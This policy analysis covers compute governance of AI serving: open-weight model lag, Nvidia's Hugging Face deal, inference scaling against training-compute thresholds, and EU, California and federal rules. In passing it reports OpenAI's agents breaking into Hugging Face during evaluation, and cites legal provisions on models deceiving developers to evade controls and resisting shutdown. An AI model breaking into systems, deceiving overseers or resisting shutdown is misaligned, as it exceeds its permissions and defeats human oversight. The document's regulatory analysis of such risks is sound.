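That comparison comes from the best available measurement of how quickly frontier ability reaches ordinary hardware. Epoch AI compared models that fit on one top-end gaming card, such as the RTX 5090 (then under $2,500), with the best models of any size, and found a lag of 6 to 12 months. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer because small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks. Its own table gives this some support, since Qwen3 30B matched o1 on the combined index but scored 71% against o1's 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The data end in August 2025, so they include none of the 2026 models.

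Someone who can rent or buy a server can do better than that. Using its own capabilities index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size had been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. In October 2025 the estimate was three months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers cannot train on. The private figure seems the better guide to real use. Still, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged two open models from that summer, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had brought Anthropic large revenues.

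Running a large model requires substantial hardware, but such hardware is not rare. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, take up 671 gigabytes. That is far too much for a gaming card, but it fits on a server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, which has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory. Owners outside China and the hyperscalers hold nearly 5 million H100-equivalents, enough to run more than 100,000 copies of a large model at a generous 40 chips per copy.

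Chips that companies such as Google design themselves weaken Nvidia's leverage, but not that of the whole supply chain. If Nvidia refused to sell chips, it would barely affect Google's TPU capacity, which is equivalent to 4 million H100s. In early 2026, Anthropic was also planning to buy large numbers of TPUs for itself. But Google's chips still depend on TSMC and the same memory makers as Nvidia's, and nearly everyone outside China relies on these few companies.

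China has the most developed alternative, though it is small. Its share is just over 5% of 20 million H100-equivalents, or about a million, slightly less than Anthropic alone was using. That excludes smuggled chips and foreign data centres rented by Chinese companies. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power during 2025, at least by rated speed, after tighter US controls interrupted Nvidia's sales. In its *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), Air Street Press, the publishing arm of an AI investor, found that the number of research papers citing Huawei's Ascend 910 chip rose from 137 to 213 in a year. Papers citing Apple chips rose from 741 to 998, which it attributed to people running models on their own computers. Citations are only loosely related to what people use, but both increases are in hardware that American cloud companies do not control.

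Chinese AI models are used more widely outside China than Chinese chips are. Companies in the United States increasingly use Chinese open-weight models because they can be cheaper than closed American ones, according to HotNews.ro's *Cei doi politicieni care au intervenit personal ca Jensen Huang să revină* (2026), a Romanian article based on Reuters reporting. Restricting chip sales to China does not restrict the use of Chinese models on computers in the United States.

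### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Model weights usually come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion. According to Nvidia, the site has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. The deal would give the largest designer of AI chips ownership of a main distribution channel for open-weight models. Nvidia expects to close it in the first half of 2027.

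The owner of a site that hosts models for download can remove a model, require people to identify themselves before downloading it, and see which accounts downloaded what. This is a way to control serving that does not depend on chips. It works best before a model becomes popular, because once thousands of people have the files, they can keep running them and upload them to another site.

The commercial worry is that Nvidia would favour its own hardware. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution ...". Nvidia has promised that the site will stay open to all and that users will not need Nvidia chips. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) leaves open whether Nvidia will steer developers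 toward its products anyway. It could do so without breaking the promise, for example by ensuring that new models run best on its chips at release.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, once called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI, according to HotHardware's *It's Official*. He now defends the company's sale to Nvidia as a way to "avoid too much concentration of power", as quoted in Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. A better-funded Hugging Face could help more people run models without OpenAI or Anthropic, but they would then depend on one chip designer, whose management can change, instead of a few model developers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, and Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reported immediate concern among developers about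 whether his successor would keep supporting open models.

### Is concentration a reason for oversight or against it?

Oversight is easier when a regulator has only a few companies to deal with. A reporting duty on five hyperscalers would cover around 70% of AI compute. With CoreWeave included, the duty would also cover most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's serving capacity, even if neither developer cooperated.

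The objection is that whoever can oversee inference through these companies can also decide who gets to use AI. A government could press a few companies to drop a political opponent or a foreign newspaper, and the companies could cite "safety" to refuse customers they dislike. The companies also have commercial incentives to misuse this power. Google rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it, so a duty to monitor customers' workloads would require Google to collect information about a rival.

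Regulatory capture is already a practical concern. HotNews.ro reports that President Trump and Vice-President Vance intervened personally in Nvidia's decision to reinstate Huang because they believed only he would defend American open-weight models. Huang had urged lawmakers to avoid premature restrictions on these models, which increase demand for Nvidia's chips beyond a few large developers. He may be right about the policy, but a government that relied on Nvidia to limit who can serve models would be asking it to shrink its own market. Large cloud providers might have the opposite bias and welcome expensive customer checks that smaller competitors could not afford.

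Defenders of compute governance can reply that the concentration exists with or without oversight. Nvidia already decides who waits for chips, and cloud companies already choose their customers, mostly in private. A law could reduce the companies' arbitrary power by requiring them to publish their grounds for refusal and give customers a right of appeal. This argument is good as it applies to companies, but it is weaker for governments because the same law would give officials new power. Sastry and colleagues recognised this danger and recommended leaving small-scale computing alone and attaching procedural safeguards to any controls. Competition law is another check, but it works slowly. The Justice Department's examination of Nvidia began under President Biden and had produced no lawsuit by October 2026.

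Open-weight models provide a different kind of protection, because a person refused by every major cloud can still run one that is perhaps four to ten months behind the frontier, on a rented server or at home. How reassuring this is depends on what oversight is meant to prevent. If the danger lies in serving the newest models to millions of people, or in running huge numbers of AI agents at once, then controlling the large fleets addresses most of it and leaves people outside them a useful amount of freedom. But if one copy of last year's model is enough to do serious harm, the concentration of chip ownership helps a regulator very little, because that copy can run outside the large fleets.

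## Theoretical arguments about training thresholds when serving adds capability

A training-compute threshold sorts models by how much computation their training used. This is a good guide to what a model can do only if its abilities are mostly fixed when training ends. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model whose scores on hard mathematics problems rose as it used more computation on each. If models can gain ability this way after training, one below the threshold might match one above it.

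### How extra inference buys ability

An operator can spend more inference on a problem by letting the model reason for longer before it answers, or by having it make many separate attempts from which software picks one. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues work out what repeated attempts can achieve. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a perfect checker can recognise a correct answer, then for k attempts:

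Chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and would almost always solve it at least once in 1,000. Without a checker to identify the correct answer, the software might choose the most common one. If there are only two possible answers, more attempts then push the success rate toward 100% when the model is right more than half the time on a single attempt, and toward zero when it is right less than half the time. If the model lacks a skill that the problem requires, its chance of success on each attempt is zero, so extra attempts don't help.

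So the benefit varies a great deal between tasks. Still, several authors have tried to estimate an average exchange rate between inference and training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay from February 2025, cites work suggesting that ten times as much inference often improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. He suggests a rule of thumb:

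Effective powers of ten = powers of ten of pre-training + 0.7 × powers of ten of extra inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with almost 10²⁷ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Its actual training compute would still be below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The evidence for the rule is thin. Ord cites a 2021 study of board games and a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI, both older than o1. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use the same Epoch AI analysis and stress its limits. They read it as showing that, for most abilities, 100 to 1,000 times as much inference can replace about 100 times as much training compute, after which more inference brings no improvement. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times as much inference can replace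 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute. On most tasks, Ord's 10²⁴ model would therefore stop improving at about the level of a 10²⁶ model.

Ord expects better techniques to delay these plateaus. His example is OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini in a published test and was still improving. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, so some of the improvement must have come from training.

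### One long task and a billion short ones

Ability depends on the inference compute used for a single task, not the total across all tasks. Suppose a model uses 10¹¹ FLOP per token, which corresponds to about 50 billion active parameters.

| Use | Tokens | Inference compute | Share of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 1,000 | 10¹⁴ FLOP | one hundred-billionth |
| One very long task | 1 billion | 10²⁰ FLOP | one hundred-thousandth |
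| One day of a popular chat service | 1 trillion | 10²³ FLOP | one hundredth |
| 100 days of that service | 100 trillion | 10²⁵ FLOP | all of it |

The long task gets a million times as much inference as an ordinary answer. By Ord's rule, that would be worth more than a 10,000-fold increase in pre-training compute, if the model could use it all. Yet it would add only 0.1% to the service's compute for the day. The chat service passes 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days while using no more than 10¹⁴ FLOP on any answer. A regulator who monitored only total compute would therefore notice the chat service but miss the long task.

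The long task would also cost only around $1,100, based on about 560 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips running at 5% of their peak speed and rented for $2 an hour. It would cost somewhat more if the model had to process very long texts at once. One stream at 100 tokens a second would need almost four months to produce a billion tokens, but 1,000 parallel streams would finish in under three hours.

### Ord's two scenarios

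Ord argues that the governance consequences depend on where developers use the extra inference. In one scenario, pre-training stalls and developers improve their products mainly by using more inference on each request. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks, so a powerful new model would spread through the economy more slowly. Rich users would also get better answers than poor users. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference.

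If more of the compute went to serving, which operators can spread over many sites, a government would find it harder to track frontier models by watching the largest data centres. Stolen or published model weights would lose some of their value because whoever ran the model would still have to pay for inference. That bill would be very large for someone who wants to compete with ChatGPT, but it might be $1,100 for someone who wants one hard problem solved.

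Ord acknowledged this exception when he revised the essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI in October. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) says that inference scaling would only "somewhat" reduce the importance of weights, and that misuse involving a small number of tasks could become easier. In February he wrote that inference scaling would "derail" governance by training thresholds, but in October he wrote that it would "potentially undermine" it, and he dropped the 0.7 rule. He now says that regulators need not abandon thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still use a lot of compute in training and can benefit from long inference as well.

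The revision goes further than the original on other tools, adding that customer checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls are likely to do less to control the spread of AI because more companies can supply inference. This is only half convincing for export controls, because Ord also says that who can get inference compute will matter more than who has the weights, and export controls restrict access to that compute. A country short of chips could still run a few very long tasks, but it could not offer them to millions of people. Export controls would become worse at denying a country an ability altogether but better at limiting how widely the country could use it.

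In Ord's other scenario, developers use the extra inference inside training. They run a model at great length to produce better answers than it normally gives, train a new model to give those answers directly, and repeat. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. For each move, it searched through possible continuations, running its neural network thousands of times. After every 25,000 games the program played against itself, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and who had won. Within three days, the program won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The finished network played at a professional level even without search. Ord doubts that this would work as well for language models, and notes that no company was known to have done it successfully by October 2025.

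If it did work, many of the consequences would reverse. The new ability would be in the weights, so theft and publication would matter as much as before. The compute would also count toward a training threshold. Ord's concern here is secrecy. He reads the EU's AI Act as requiring oversight only once a model goes on the market, so a company could repeat the cycle many times before anyone outside knew. (Legal scholars disagree about this: Ansari cites one who finds that the Act covers most internal use.)

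This kind of training may not need one huge data centre either. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers ran reinforcement learning over a global network that anyone could add machines to. The developers reportedly used about four times as much compute on inference as on training.

Real companies do both, and the share of its compute that Anthropic keeps for research and internal use is easily large enough for the scenario to happen inside the company. A regulator who planned only for long inference by customers would not be ready for it.

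### Three gaps

*The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi at a 2026 machine-learning conference, is the most compact recent statement of the problem. It identifies three gaps in current governance and proposes a reform for each.

He calls the first "threshold decoupling", in which a model trained with less compute than the threshold can match frontier models if it runs for longer. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that a model below the threshold can be very capable, but weak evidence that inference made the difference, because o1 also reasons at length. DeepSeek may have trained its model more efficiently.

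The matching reform is a duty to declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can select for one call to the model. Signed technical specifications and logs would back up the declaration. But a budget for one call does not limit a whole task, because an AI agent working with tools such as a web browser can make hundreds of calls for a single job. The 2025 paper *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* adds that it is often unclear what counts as one run, since one agent can store its results for another to pick up later.

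Caparelli Piochi says that agents' total inference can far exceed the compute used to train the model. This is true of all their tasks combined, but hardly of a single task. A task with 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each, at 10¹¹ FLOP per token, would use about 1/700,000 of DeepSeek-R1's training compute.

The second gap is "evaluation staleness". A developer tests a model for dangerous abilities with a fixed amount of inference, then releases it with a larger amount, so the test results no longer describe the product. Caparelli Piochi notes that small models reasoning at length can beat models 14 times their size running at standard settings. He proposes that developers run these tests at the largest inference budget they will offer.

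This is the most useful of his reforms because the tester observes what the model can do and needs no exchange rate between training and inference. For agents, the tests should set a budget for the whole task, including tools and repeated calls. They should also cover several budgets, since a score that is still rising at the largest one suggests that a determined user could get further. Cost limits this kind of testing. At $1,100 a task, running 500 tasks of a billion tokens each would cost about $560,000 for one pass, which a frontier developer could easily afford but a university group probably could not.

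The third gap is "reasoning opacity." Some companies hide their models' reasoning from outsiders, and visible reasoning does not always reflect what determined the answer. Caparelli Piochi would require companies to log the reasoning in full for high-risk uses and show it to auditors on request. He concedes that the logs are valuable only if they reflect the underlying computation, which researchers cannot yet guarantee. This problem would remain even if every dangerous model were above a threshold.

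All three reforms work best when a company serves its own model. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi would replace the budget declaration with a disclosure in the model's documentation, which would inform users but not limit how long they could run the model.

### Attempts to repair the threshold

The simplest repair is to add inference compute to the training total. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) recommends monitoring inference compute, along with data and algorithmic progress, now that larger pre-training runs may no longer drive most improvement. A combined total could give a government valuable information, but it would work badly as a trigger for legal duties. If the chat model in the table had taken 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, it would cross 10²⁵ on its fortieth day of service, even though the model had not changed since its release. If the weights were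 public and a hundred companies served the model, nobody would know the total.

Counting inference also makes oversight more intrusive. Ansari points out that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. Ord objected in his February essay that thresholds are meant to regulate dangerous objects, and that adding inference would turn them into rules about dangerous uses.

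Pistillo and Villalobos avoid the popularity problem by measuring inference per request. They would convert any inference above a normal level into an equivalent amount of training compute and add that to the model's actual training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, they put the normal level at about 10¹¹ FLOP, and in their example a developer uses 10¹⁵. They describe this as an increase of three orders of magnitude, though it is four, and treat it as equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute. The model therefore counts as 10²⁶ FLOP and crosses the EU threshold.

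The bigger difficulty is that the normal level is set too low. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP to train and 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate one token. Pistillo and Villalobos's figure for a request is therefore about right for one token. By that standard, an ordinary 1,000-token answer already uses about 1,000 times the normal level, and any chatbot trained with 10²³ FLOP or more would cross the EU threshold. They say that hundreds of models exceed 10²³ FLOP. The rule would need a more realistic baseline, such as the compute needed for an answer of typical length, and a new estimate of the exchange rate based on it.

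Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of logarithms, which they call "straightforward, albeit imperfect":

Score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

With a = 1 and b = 0.7, this is much the same as Ord's rule. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 33.8 if it uses 10¹⁴ FLOP on an answer and 38 if it uses 10²⁰. A model trained with ten times as much compute scores 34.8 when it uses 10¹⁴ FLOP on an answer. The formula reflects the idea that a smaller model can overtake a larger one, but the score depends on the task, so a regulator has to decide which task to assume. Using a year's total inference instead would make things worse, because a hundredfold increase in customers would add 1.4 to the score, as much as a 25-fold increase in training compute.

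No value of b would be right for every task, either. It should be high for a problem whose answers software can check and zero for one the model cannot solve. A law would have to fix one value or let officials argue about it case by case.

Ord suggests keeping the usual threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to make good use of long inference. The advantages are that this is still a rule about models and that developers can know before release whether it applies. The lower threshold would also have covered DeepSeek-R1. By the 0.7 rule, the gap between the two thresholds corresponds to about 700 times as much inference, which is plausible for a demanding task.

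But if most leading models learn to reason at length, the lower line becomes the only one that matters, and many more developers fall under the rules. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and a line ten times lower would cover more. The lower line is also fairly easy to evade. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that teaching a model to benefit from long inference can take very little data or compute, so a developer could publish an ordinary model just below 10²⁶ and leave that training to someone else.

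Regulators could also drop compute thresholds and regulate models by what they can do in tests. Ord's revision favours relying more on tests that assume a large inference budget. Tests are clearly better than compute for deciding which safeguards a model needs, but worse for deciding which models to test, because there are a very large number to choose from and a developer cannot test a model it has not yet trained. Caputo makes a similar point about the EU, where officials can classify a model by its abilities but will probably rely on the compute figure because it gives them a clear cutoff.

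### Thresholds as a first filter

The main defence of thresholds is practical. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute should only select models for closer examination, after which tests and risk assessments determine what the developer must do. They say it suits this limited purpose better than any alternative because it correlates with ability, costs little to calculate, and is available before training starts. Compute providers can also check it without learning the developer's secrets, and a threshold spares small companies, which cannot afford large training runs.

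Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued against thresholds in a 2024 paper. As Ansari summarises it, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that thresholds ignore what happens after training. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer by the AI developer Cohere, cites her work and separates two objections: factors other than compute affect a model's ability, and factors other than ability affect its risk. The second objection applies equally to capability tests, since a test does not show who will use a model or for what. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. Compute can be a good filter even if it is an imperfect measure of risk.

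This reply deals well with false positives. If a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer pays for some tests and the regulator takes no further action. But inference scaling causes false negatives, and nothing later in the process catches a dangerous model that the filter let through.

How serious these arguments are depends on what the threshold is for. If a government wants to examine the most capable models in the world, a training threshold should keep working, because their developers have strong reasons to use large amounts of compute in both training and serving. Heim and Koessler are right about this aim. Hooker is right about a different aim, which is to examine every model above a fixed level of danger. The threshold will miss more of those models each year as training becomes more efficient and users run models for longer.

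Some of the original arguments for training compute thresholds are now weaker. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. According to Ord, xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4, released in 2025, so leaving out reinforcement learning would roughly halve the model's official figure. Heim and Koessler also said that thresholds are hard to evade because a developer who cuts training compute gets a weaker model. A developer could now compensate with longer inference, though Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that many companies would, since every request would cost more. That cost should deter a company with millions of customers, but not someone with a single problem worth spending heavily on.

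Heim and Koessler expected thresholds to need revising and supplementing with other measures. They suggested, for example, combining training compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models. Total inference could serve the same purpose once a model is in service. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service that Heim co-authored, proposes regular reviews of the threshold. It also suggests that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training. No measure of inference could give such early notice, because nobody knows at that point how customers will use the model.

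Reviews alone do not show whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms and longer inference are reasons to lower it. Evidence that models near the threshold are harmless, or many small developers crossing it, would be a reason to raise it. The disagreement is also narrower than it may look, since Pistillo, who wants to close the inference loophole, is the lead author of LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which defends thresholds as a trigger for reporting and evaluation.

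### Questions that need measurements

We cannot establish by argument alone how much danger long inference adds, because the exchange rates come mostly from games, mathematics and code. Ord's revision illustrates misuse with someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons, but his account of inference scaling fits computer hacking better. Software can check within seconds whether an attack on a test system worked, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that succeeds, while checking a biological design may take weeks in a laboratory. Long inference may therefore raise the risk of cyberattacks far more than that of biological attacks, and a single exchange rate for "capability" would hide the difference. To find out, testers would have to run the same models, including some trained with less compute than the thresholds, on both kinds of task at several inference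 budgets.

It is also unclear how often people use very large token budgets. If billion-token tasks are rare and come from a few known customers, a provider could review them individually, and training thresholds would need little change. If millions of people run them, a law based only on training compute will miss much of what models can do. Providers that charge by the token already have much of the data needed to tell which is true.

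## What laws and official guidance say about serving

Model providers hold most of the data on how people use long inference, and whether they must share any of it with a government depends on the law. A legal duty has a trigger, which determines who must comply, and a reach, which determines what they must do and for how long. For example, a law can apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and require their developers to report accidents for as long as the models stay in service.

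In September 2026, Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, US Executive Order 14110 and the UK's voluntary code, and found their thresholds "silent on inference". He did not include US state laws. His finding is nearly right about what triggers the rules, but wrong about what they cover, which includes inference.

### How the EU's strictest rules begin to apply

The AI Act places its strictest model obligations on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding this threshold or learning that the model will exceed it. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*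 (2025) ask developers to estimate the total before pre-training starts and allow an error of up to 30% in the estimate. The guidelines do not bind developers, but they explain how the Commission will interpret the Act when enforcing it.

The threshold may soon need changing. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

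The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission should consider, some of which concern serving. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there, and the number of end users is also a criterion. Popularity can therefore give the Commission a reason to act, but it does not trigger duties automatically.

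The duties also depend on the developer placing the model on the EU market. The Act's opening article, in the copy archived by the research group ETO, covers both the supply and the use of AI systems, but for general-purpose models it covers only placing them on the market. Offering a model through an API, the interface that lets other companies' software send it requests, counts as placing it on the market, whether or not customers pay. But a company that trains a large model and keeps it for its own researchers has not clearly done so. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. The least certain part of the test for when the EU duties apply is how much internal use is exempt.

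### Inference that the EU counts as training

A recital of the Act (an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation) includes synthetic data generation in cumulative training compute. To apply this, the Commission requires developers who train a model on non-public synthetic data to count the compute for the forward passes that generated the data, including any data they discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

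The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning rollouts by name. But a model generates this text in private and then learns from it, and the general rule is to count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". A developer would have a hard time arguing that the compute used for rollouts doesn't count.

Counting the compute used to generate rollouts can push a model over the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pre-training, and its developer then trains it on one in ten of the rollouts it generates. Generating a token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP and training on it takes 6 × 10¹¹, so each generated token adds an average of 2.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP to the total. The model passes 10²⁵ FLOP after about 15 trillion generated tokens. If only the training step counted, it would take about 67 trillion.

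Developers may leave out compute spent on safety tests, on experiments that only taught their staff something, and on training the separate models that score rollouts. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, they may also leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 10²⁶ FLOP and has it write a trillion tokens of private training text at 10¹² FLOP per token, or 10²⁴ FLOP in total. If a smaller model then uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to learn from this and other text, its counted compute is 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the threshold.

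The same exclusion affects the cycle that worried Ord, in which a company runs a model at great length, trains a successor on the answers, and repeats. The compute used in the long runs counts toward the successor's total, but if each successor starts from a new pre-training run, the compute used to train all the earlier models does not.

Computation used to serve customers does not count toward the threshold. The recital refers to work done "prior to deployment", and answering a question does not change the model. A customer can therefore run a model at 10,000 times the usual inference budget without moving it any closer to the threshold. The Commission reads the rule as counting further training after release, because it treats later development by the same company as part of the same model. It tells developers below the threshold to keep tracking their total after release. A developer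 could therefore acquire new duties for a model already in service, but only by training it further.

### EU duties while a model is in service

Article 55 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers of systemic-risk models to test each model and to assess and mitigate risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of it. Developers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The European Commission expects risk assessment to continue throughout the model's lifecycle, which it says begins with pre-training and includes use.

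The security duty matters particularly for serving because a developer has to keep a copy of the weights at every site that serves the model, usually on rented machines, and someone who steals one copy has the whole model. Article 55 makes no exception for serving sites or for hardware the developer doesn't own. But a recital softens the duty with the words "if appropriate", so a developer could dispute how far it extends to a cloud company's facilities.

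The bigger gap is that these duties fall on the model's provider, which generally excludes companies that only host another developer's open-weight model. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. If a hundred companies serve the same downloaded model, the original developer must report serious incidents that it may have no way of detecting, while the hosts that could detect them have no such duty under Article 55.

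Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, even if they serve those models to millions of people in the meantime.

Other parts of the Act apply to serving without any compute threshold. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and mark synthetic content so that software can recognise it, since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking. These duties apply to small chatbots as well as frontier models. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, but the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

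### State laws and internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model has some duties, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have more. Of these two criteria, serving directly affects only revenue, since developers earn much of their money by selling access to their models.

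A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The larger developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries cover internal inference, which the EU's market-based trigger may miss. But developers make the assessments themselves, and the law does not require them to say how much compute they use internally or for what.

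The definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of the model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. A break-in like that, which injures nobody, would probably be reportable only if it met the conditions of the deception provision or caused damage on a catastrophic scale. A serious event during internal inference can therefore go unreported, even though the law covers internal inference.

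New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, with the same compute and revenue tests, but the Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days.

Illinois's SB 315 belongs to the same group. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites analysts at the law firm DLA Piper who think a federal draft borrowed from frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois. Since that draft combines a revenue test with a training test, SB 315 probably uses a similar trigger. The resemblance is weak evidence about its deadlines or penalties.

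### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published that draft in June 2026. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a frontier model. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* says these companies would have to report critical safety incidents to the federal government.

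The draft would also have divided federal and state power along the line between training and serving. For three years it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate activity at or after deployment. It is unclear whether internal use counts as development or deployment. A company whose researchers run an unreleased model is doing inference, but it has not deployed the model in the ordinary sense. Its lawyers could have argued that California's internal-use rules regulated development and therefore no longer applied.

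Obernolte and Trahan then put part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, July 2026). According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements vary with developer size and include independent audits, incident reports and "ongoing assessments". Assessments that continue after release would cover the served model.

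By November Trahan was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than itself. That would largely remove the argument about what counts as development. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further models largely without people. Much of that work is inference inside the developer's own data centres, so these rules would apply to internal use more directly than a summary of catastrophic risks does.

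None of this is law. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January must be reintroduced. Trahan's party will then control the House, which improves her chances there, but the Republican president has opposed restrictions on AI.

Another bill, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would have the Commerce Department decide which models to cover based on their capabilities, without using compute. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have seven days to report events including attempts to resist shutdown and theft of weights, even if no one is hurt. This approach could cover a model that becomes dangerous through long inference despite modest training compute, but officials would first have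 to know about the model's abilities.

### The cluster test in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023, since revoked, was the closest the United States came to a duty based on hardware alone. Besides the 10²⁶ threshold for models, it required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The order defined such a cluster as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", connected by networking "of over 100 Gbit/s", with a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10²⁰ operations per second "for training AI".

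An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at peak, so meeting the test would take about 100,000 H100s, or half as many if 8-bit operations count. Colossus 1, the data centre that SpaceXAI leased to Anthropic, has about 220,000 GPUs and would easily have met the test when it was training Grok.

Whether the cluster would still qualify if Anthropic used it only for serving depends on what "for training AI" means. If the phrase describes the cluster's purpose, a cluster used only for serving is exempt. If it describes how to measure the cluster's capacity, the test is how fast the cluster could train a model, even if it never does. The second reading fits better with "theoretical maximum", and it avoids the odd result that a cluster enters and leaves the rule whenever its operator loads different software. On that reading, a serving cluster of this size and network speed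 would have been covered.

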